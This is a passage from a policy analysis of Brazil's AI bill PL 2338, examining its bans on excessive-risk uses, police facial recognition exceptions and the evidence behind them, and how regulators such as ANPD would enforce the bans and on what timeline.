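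These results are real, and they support the best argument for exception (d). A judge had already ordered the arrest of the wanted people, and the victims of their crimes have an interest in seeing those orders carried out. Supporters can add that officers working from memory or an old photograph also stop the wrong people, and leave less of a record when they do. Rio has since extended its network. According to Expresso Carioca, public transport operators gave the Military Police access to more than 1,000 cameras in stations and on roads.

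But arrest totals do not show how many people the cameras scanned, how many innocent people the police stopped, or how many of the fugitives the police would have found anyway. Without those figures, nobody can work out the share of alerts that were correct, the most important number in the example above.

The critics' figures have gaps too. Many come from CESeC, a research centre on public security in Rio de Janeiro. In *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a presentation to deputies in September 2025, its coordinator, Pablo Nunes, said that Brazil had 442 facial recognition projects "potentially" watching 87 million people, about two-fifths of the population. The 87 million is better understood as the number of people the projects could reach than as a count of faces scanned, and his slides do not show how CESeC calculated it.

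CESeC has also documented 24 cases of facial recognition failure between 2019 and April 2025, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). In the best-known case, military police removed João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old personal trainer, from the stands of a stadium in Aracaju during a final in April 2024. Transparência Brasil describes a case from April 2025 in which a camera at a São Paulo health clinic matched an 80-year-old man to a wanted rapist, and police held him for ten hours. In Sergipe, the technology misidentified one woman twice at the same event.

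These 24 cases show that serious errors happen and that human review does not always stop them, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Comparing them with the hundreds of arrests would not show that errors are rare, because the authorities can count every arrest, while researchers learn of an error only if the victim complains or a journalist reports it.

The campaign also argues that the errors fall mainly on Black people. Gomes accepted that wrong matches particularly affect marginalised groups. *Gender Shades* (2018), a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that the coalition cites, tested software that guesses a person's gender, not software that matches faces to a watchlist. It gives reason to suspect unequal errors in Brazilian police systems, but measuring them would require the police to publish their alerts and outcomes.

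São Paulo's Smart Sampa is the system with some evidence about crime itself. Critics objected to the plan at a city council hearing in December 2022 (Câmara Municipal de São Paulo, 2022). They described at least 20,000 cameras meant to spot wanted people, vehicle number plates, lost objects and "suspicious attitudes", with images shared among traffic, ambulance, civil defence and municipal guard services.

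CESeC later tested its effect with a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change in crime where the cameras operated with the change over the same period in places without them. This gives an estimate of the cameras' effect that excludes trends common to both. Nunes reports no significant change in São Paulo's crime indicators.

The finding is more informative than arrest totals or individual errors because it compares São Paulo with other places. It still depends on whether crime in São Paulo would have followed the same trend as in those places without the cameras, and there is no obvious match for a city of that size. "No significant change" can also mean that the data were too noisy to detect a small effect. Because the study measured crime, it counts against the claim that the cameras make the city noticeably safer, but it does not contradict the narrower claim that Smart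 Sampa helps police find fugitives.

That distinction matters because facial recognition is expensive. Nunes says Smart Sampa costs R$10 million a month. Transparência Brasil reports that Bahia has spent R$600 million on facial recognition since 2019, and that in Goiás several newly opened companies without expertise won contracts worth millions, usually without competitive bidding. If the main benefit is capturing fugitives, a government should compare the results with what ordinary police work would achieve for the same money.

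### Pressure to loosen the rule

Before the Senate vote, Mecias de Jesus proposed in Amendment 131 to delete item IV and paragraph 2, which would have left live facial recognition neither banned nor expressly high risk. Gomes rejected the amendment because remote identification produces false positives and false negatives, especially for vulnerable groups. His reasoning breaks off after "Por fim" ("finally"), so any further argument is missing. His objection also applies to exception (d), since facial recognition is no more accurate when the person sought has a warrant against them.

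According to a statement by the campaign, which opposes his view, Ribeiro called the Senate text "too restrictive" and said that limiting facial recognition would affect essential sectors such as public security. If the exceptions already allow nearly everything the police do now, the rule mainly restricts private users and investigations without a warrant. Ribeiro could reasonably want to clarify how the rule applies to stadiums and shops, but the case that the Senate text would stop the police from finding wanted people is weaker.

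Congress may settle part of the matter in another bill, PL 1828/2023, by the deputy Rodrigo Gambale, which sets general rules for facial recognition by public bodies and operators of essential public services. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* describes the draft that the deputy Isnaldo Bulhões Jr. prepared for a floor vote in July 2026. The draft would allow facial recognition cameras in bus, train and metro stations, on platforms and inside carriages, in public streets and in public buildings. Users would have to ensure transparency, data security, human intervention and respect for fundamental rights. A search for a missing person would need a formal request from a relative or a competent authority, a fixed time limit and an auditable record.

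The draft bases its rules on where cameras are used, whereas Article 13 bases them on purpose. The draft is stricter on missing people, for whom Article 13's exception (b) sets no such procedure. It looks more permissive on streets and public transport, because the Chamber's description mentions neither a list of permitted purposes nor a judge. The draft prohibits "mass surveillance", but finding one face on a metro platform with a camera requires scanning everyone there. Unless the final law defines the term, police and campaigners will both be able to claim that the law supports them.

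The Senate received PL 1828 from the Chamber at the end of August 2026, and the bill was awaiting referral on 1 September (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023*, 2026). If PL 1828 and PL 2338 both became law without a clause to reconcile them, the police could cite PL 1828 as the more specific law and treat its list of places as permission to scan. A defendant could reply that Article 13 of PL 2338 still limits the purposes for which they may scan.

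## Who can change the list and who would enforce it

The 2023 text would have let a regulator add to the bans. In AGORA's translation, Article 16 made the competent authority responsible for regulating excessive-risk systems, and Article 18 had it update the lists of both excessive-risk and high-risk systems. The authority first had to consult any sectoral regulator, hold public consultations and hearings, and carry out a regulatory impact analysis, a study of a planned rule's likely effects. A new entry had to meet only one of nine criteria. Some were very loose, including one that covered any system that might "negatively impact" the use of a service, such as a bank chatbot that malfunctions.

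The Senate text keeps this power for high-risk uses only. Article 15 lets the SIA identify new ones using eleven criteria, including how reversible the harm is and whether the system affects vulnerable groups. Article 16 requires public participation and a regulatory impact analysis first. The sectoral authorities then draw up the lists for their own fields. They must state the legal consequences of each addition, hear the affected industries and allow a transition period.

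### Only Congress can add a ban

Under the Senate text, only Congress can add to the list of banned uses, by amending the law. Article 13 has no phrase such as "among others", and Articles 15 and 16 refer only to high risk. Coalizão Direitos na Rede has claimed that the list is open to additions, but that was true only of the 2023 text. In his December 2024 opinion, Gomes argued that the high-risk list should be open and illustrative so that regulators could respond to new situations, but he did not make that argument for the bans.

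Some other powers come close to changing the list. Under Article 12, paragraph 4, the competent authority can reclassify a single system, but only into an existing class. It could find that a supposedly harmless app fits Article 13, but could not add an eighth ban to cover it. Article 50 allows the permanent suspension of a system whose operator breaks the law, which amounts to a ban on that product, though a competitor could still sell a similar one.

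Article 78 provides the only regular review. Every four years, the SIA would have to study whether the law needs improving and send Congress a non-binding opinion, to which Congress would have no duty to respond. Marcos Rogério had proposed that Congress itself review the law within three years, but Gomes accepted the idea only in part.

Article 55 may also provide a way to loosen the bans. It lets regulators waive "rules under their competence" for companies in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of a new product. If that phrase covers rules the regulator enforces, ANPD could suspend a ban for a company in the trial. But it more plausibly covers only rules the regulator wrote, which would leave the bans in force, because an agency cannot normally set aside an act of Congress.

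### Congress or a regulator

There are good reasons to leave bans to Congress. A ban can end a business, so companies should be able to tell from the law whether their products are legal. What to ban is also often a political choice. Whether police may scan a crowd for fugitives, for example, depends on how much privacy people will give up for security, and members of Congress can answer to voters for that choice in a way that a regulator cannot.

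The argument for letting a regulator change the list of bans is that it could act faster than Congress. The Senate took 19 months to pass PL 2338, and the Chamber has had it for longer than that without a vote. Gomes defended keeping the high-risk list open by warning that a fixed one would make the law static and give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky uses were not on it. A fixed list of bans would give the same advantage to a company that invents a new form of manipulation. One compromise would be to let ANPD impose a temporary ban that lapses unless Congress confirms it.

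CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, proposed a mixture of the two in a 2026 technical note on the bill. Its members come from government, business, academia and civil society. The committee wants Congress to add a ban on systems meant to produce sexual images of people without their consent, and cites a SaferNet Brasil survey that found 16 cases of sexual deepfakes in schools, with 72 victims in ten states. But its draft puts the new ban under the bill's existing purpose phrase, so this ban too would not cover an image generator whose developers were merely careless.

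CGI.br would also delete "illegitimate or disproportionate" from the ban on social scoring, because it considers universal scores illegitimate by nature. It would remove crime prediction from the high-risk list. It would also make the preliminary assessment compulsory, with a simpler version for small companies, arguing that the bill makes companies responsible for managing risk but lets them skip the step that shows whether their product is legal.

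CGI.br would give regulators a larger role in deciding when live facial recognition is allowed. It would delete the four exceptions and let a sectoral authority or the residual regulator create new ones for policing, prosecution and missing people. Each new exception would need a public hearing, a prior risk assessment and a specific law to govern it. Because Congress would have to pass that law, the last condition partly restores the moratorium of the 2023 text. Neither CGI.br nor the bill identifies the sectoral authority for the police.

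CGI.br also objects to an Article 77 that reserves rules on content moderation for separate legislation, because it would stop regulators from classifying moderation systems as high risk. Gomes's 3 December draft has no such article, so its review clause (Article 78) and start dates (Article 79) probably have higher numbers in the Senate text.

### Who investigates, and what a company risks

Under Article 48, each sectoral authority makes rules, inspects and imposes penalties in its own field. Article 47 gives ANPD the same full powers over economic activities with no specific regulator, which makes it the "residual regulator". ANPD (2024) had supported a hybrid system of this kind, in which bodies such as the Central Bank and the telecoms regulator Anatel would work under one coordinator. It presented itself as the best candidate for coordinator.

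Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus tried to remove the residual power, which they saw as overlapping and too concentrated. Gomes kept it and explained that it only fills gaps. Those gaps are large, since many chatbots and image generators would have no regulator under the bill without Article 47.

ANPD can receive anonymous complaints and order audits of systems that are high risk or have significant legal effects. It can also investigate jointly with sectoral authorities, but Articles 49 and 51 mention only high-risk systems in that context. Because each regulator can inspect on its own, a company accused of a banned use would have only a weak argument that this wording puts it outside a joint investigation's authority. Congress could easily correct the wording.

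Article 50 lists six penalties:

- a warning
- a fine
- publication of the offence
- exclusion from regulatory sandboxes for up to five years
- suspension of the system, temporarily or permanently
- a prohibition on processing certain databases

The bill sets a maximum fine of R$50 million per offence "or" up to 2% of a private company's gross revenue in Brazil, counting its whole group and excluding taxes. It is unclear from this wording whether the R$50 million limit also applies to the revenue-based fine, which could otherwise reach R$200 million for a group with revenue of R$10 billion. The data protection law has a similar formula, and there the R$50 million limit does apply.

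Anyone who develops, supplies or uses a banned system must receive at least a fine. A company must also be suspended from operating, at least in part and for a time, and the bill refers here to the company's activities, not just the system's. The bill sets no minimum amount for the fine or minimum length for the suspension, so the penalty could still be light. Article 13 does not name resellers, but a regulator could argue that Congress would not punish supplying a banned system unless it meant to prohibit it.

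Mecias de Jesus's Amendment 173 would have weakened enforcement considerably. The *Emenda* would have let only sectoral authorities impose penalties, and only if no other law already punished the conduct. Its stated aim was to avoid punishing a company twice. But it also left out the minimum penalty for banned systems, an omission its justification does not mention, and nobody could have penalised companies outside a regulated sector. Gomes rejected the amendment.

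### A private app

Suppose a wellness app's chatbot persuades people with diabetes to replace their insulin with supplements that its maker sells. Anvisa could claim the case as the sectoral authority for health products. ANPD could also claim it if Anvisa's powers do not cover the chatbot. The bill lets ANPD sign agreements with other SIA members to divide such work, and they should do so early to avoid overlapping claims like these.

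Investigators would look for evidence of purpose, such as sales targets or instructions to the chatbot. If users were in immediate danger, ANPD could impose preventive measures before the case ended, including a fine that grows until the company complies. It could also reclassify the system. The final decision would include at least a fine and a partial suspension.

Article 11 would let people defend their rights in court, individually or collectively, without waiting for a regulator. Article 37 would require the judge to shift the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage or the system's workings make the case too hard to prove. Prosecutors can already bring collective civil actions under general Brazilian law. Consumer authorities could also apply their own penalties.

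### The developer's duty to prevent banned uses

If the company built a general chatbot and never meant it to give such advice, the bans on harmful behaviour and exploitation would probably not apply. Article 13, paragraph 1, still requires developers to adopt measures to curb banned uses of their systems, but it does not specify which measures or how effective they must be. A developer that ignores this duty breaks the law and faces the ordinary penalties, but not the minimum penalty for banned systems, because its product is not banned.

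CGI.br wants to strengthen this duty. Under its proposal, a regulator could class a system as excessive risk and ban it after proving in formal proceedings that the developer had repeatedly failed to act. CGI.br's example is Grok, a chatbot alleged in January 2026 to have generated abusive images of women and children on a large scale. CGI.br accepts that nobody designed Grok for this purpose but argues that its developer should be held responsible for the effects of a permissive design.

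This is a sensible way around the purpose test, because regulators can prove repeated failure from complaints and records. It also lets a regulator ban one product on evidence without giving it power over whole categories. The word "repeated" is the weakness, since a single failure can create thousands of images.

CGI.br's redraft would also narrow the duty. The Senate text applies it to all the uses in the main part of Article 13, which would normally include weapons, scoring and facial recognition. CGI.br treats that reference as a drafting error and limits the duty to the bans with a purpose test. A company that sells facial recognition to the police would then have no duty under paragraph 1 to build in safeguards, such as blocking a live search without a warrant or case number.

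### A state police force

If a state's military police connected live facial recognition to cameras along a march and identified everyone who attended, the use would be unlawful because no exception allows it. But it is unclear which member of the SIA would enforce the ban.

The sectoral authorities are all federal, but state police forces answer to their governors and have no federal regulator. ANPD's residual power does not cover them either, because it applies only to "economic activities" and policing is not one.

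Article 49 would still let ANPD ask any public body at any time for details of its AI systems, and issue a technical opinion. ANPD could probably order an audit too, since an arrest is a significant legal effect. Its power to order the police to stop is less certain. Article 50 lets ANPD take preventive measures, but mostly lists penalties without naming who imposes them. A governor could also argue that ANPD has no jurisdiction over the police.

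CGI.br notes that Brazil's data protection law does not apply to processing for public security and leaves the subject to specific legislation, which Congress has not yet passed. ANPD can issue opinions and request impact reports in this area, but it does not have its usual powers to punish. It could examine facial recognition in Paraná's state schools because schools are not public security. The AI bill has no equivalent exclusion, so Article 13 binds the police, but it is difficult to find a regulator with clear power to enforce it.

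Even if ANPD's jurisdiction were clear, it could not fine the police. Paragraph 7 of Article 50 allows every penalty against public bodies except fines. This conflicts with the minimum penalty for banned systems, which always includes a fine, but paragraph 7 should prevail because it deals specifically with public bodies. The minimum penalty also includes suspension of activities, but no regulator is going to suspend a state's activities. Suspending the facial recognition system would be the useful penalty.

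That leaves prosecutors and courts to enforce the ban. The Constitution gives prosecutors external oversight of the police, and they could ask a judge to shut down a police facial recognition system. A defendant could challenge evidence from an unlawful scan. In Buenos Aires, a system installed to find about 40,000 fugitives was used to obtain personal information on about 10 million people, according to CGI.br. An Argentine court later prohibited facial recognition there.

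Courts can act only if someone discovers the misuse. CGI.br points out that police cannot turn on facial recognition only when an exception applies, because it must already be running to catch a crime in progress. Passersby therefore cannot tell lawful searches from unlawful ones, which differ in whom officers searched for and why. Article 23 requires public bodies to record this information, but only for high-risk systems, and the bill's list of those systems does not expressly include the permitted police uses.

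### Bans before penalties

The bill would take effect in stages, counted from the day of publication.

| Day | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | The SIA and most of its supervisory powers |
| 180 | The bans in Article 13 and the rules for general-purpose and generative AI |
| 730 | Penalties, reclassification and most of the remaining law |

For 550 days, the bans would apply without the penalties in Article 50. ANPD's power to take preventive measures is in the same article, so it would be delayed too. During that time, enforcement would depend mainly on courts and existing laws, such as the consumer code.

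Some delay is reasonable, because ANPD must first consult the public and publish a method for calculating penalties. But the definitions in Article 4 and the exemptions in Article 1 start only on day 730. Read literally, the bill would apply the ban on autonomous weapons to the armed forces for 550 days, until the exemption for national defence took effect. The Senate probably did not intend this, and a court would probably read the articles together, but Congress could avoid the question by bringing Articles 1 and 4 into force at the same time as the bans. The EU's definitions and bans took effect on the same day in February 2025, with penalties six months later.

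The police would also have 550 days to use the facial recognition exceptions before Article 23 required an impact assessment.

### The president's bill and ANPD's capacity

The government sent Congress a separate bill, PL 6237/2025, to create the SIA. It reached the Chamber on 8 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*. CGI.br (2026) explains that the government wanted to avoid a "defect of initiative". Under Brazil's Constitution, only the president can introduce bills that create federal executive bodies or set their duties, but a senator introduced PL 2338. A court could therefore strike down that bill's articles on the SIA even if the president had signed them, which would leave the bans in place without the system meant to enforce them.

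The new bill would also put a new Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence at the top of the SIA, according to the text reproduced in *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025), a referral to a committee of the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB. The council, made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of ANPD, would approve strategic guidelines for ANPD and the sectoral authorities to implement. This could help regulators agree, but ministers would be guiding the body that has to check the government's own use of AI.

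Under the president's bill, ANPD and the sectoral authorities could add high-risk uses, and the council could ask them to consider doing so, but none of them could add to the list of banned (excessive-risk) uses still. The bill would no longer limit joint investigations to high-risk AI.

It extends ANPD's residual power to "economic and social activities", which a prosecutor could argue include policing. But it limits ANPD's express power to request information from public bodies to those with high-risk systems, so a police force could refuse to answer unless Congress puts biometric identification back on the high-risk list. Naming public security in the residual power would be clearer than relying on the word "social".

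ANPD has changed since the Senate vote. Marques Junior describes it as a regulatory agency by December 2025, a status that under Brazilian law brings more autonomy and fixed terms for directors. Its powers are still under discussion. According to Senado Notícias' *CCT aprova projeto que amplia medidas de proteção de dados pessoais* (2026), a Senate committee approved a bill in June 2026 to clarify ANPD's role in inspecting security standards and penalising leaks of sensitive information, and sent the bill to another committee.

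ANPD would need more staff and money to coordinate the SIA, supervise every sector without its own regulator and investigate banned uses while still enforcing data protection law. Article 74 gives the government two years to provide these resources. The bans take effect after six months, so ANPD could receive its first complaints well before it has the staff to investigate them.
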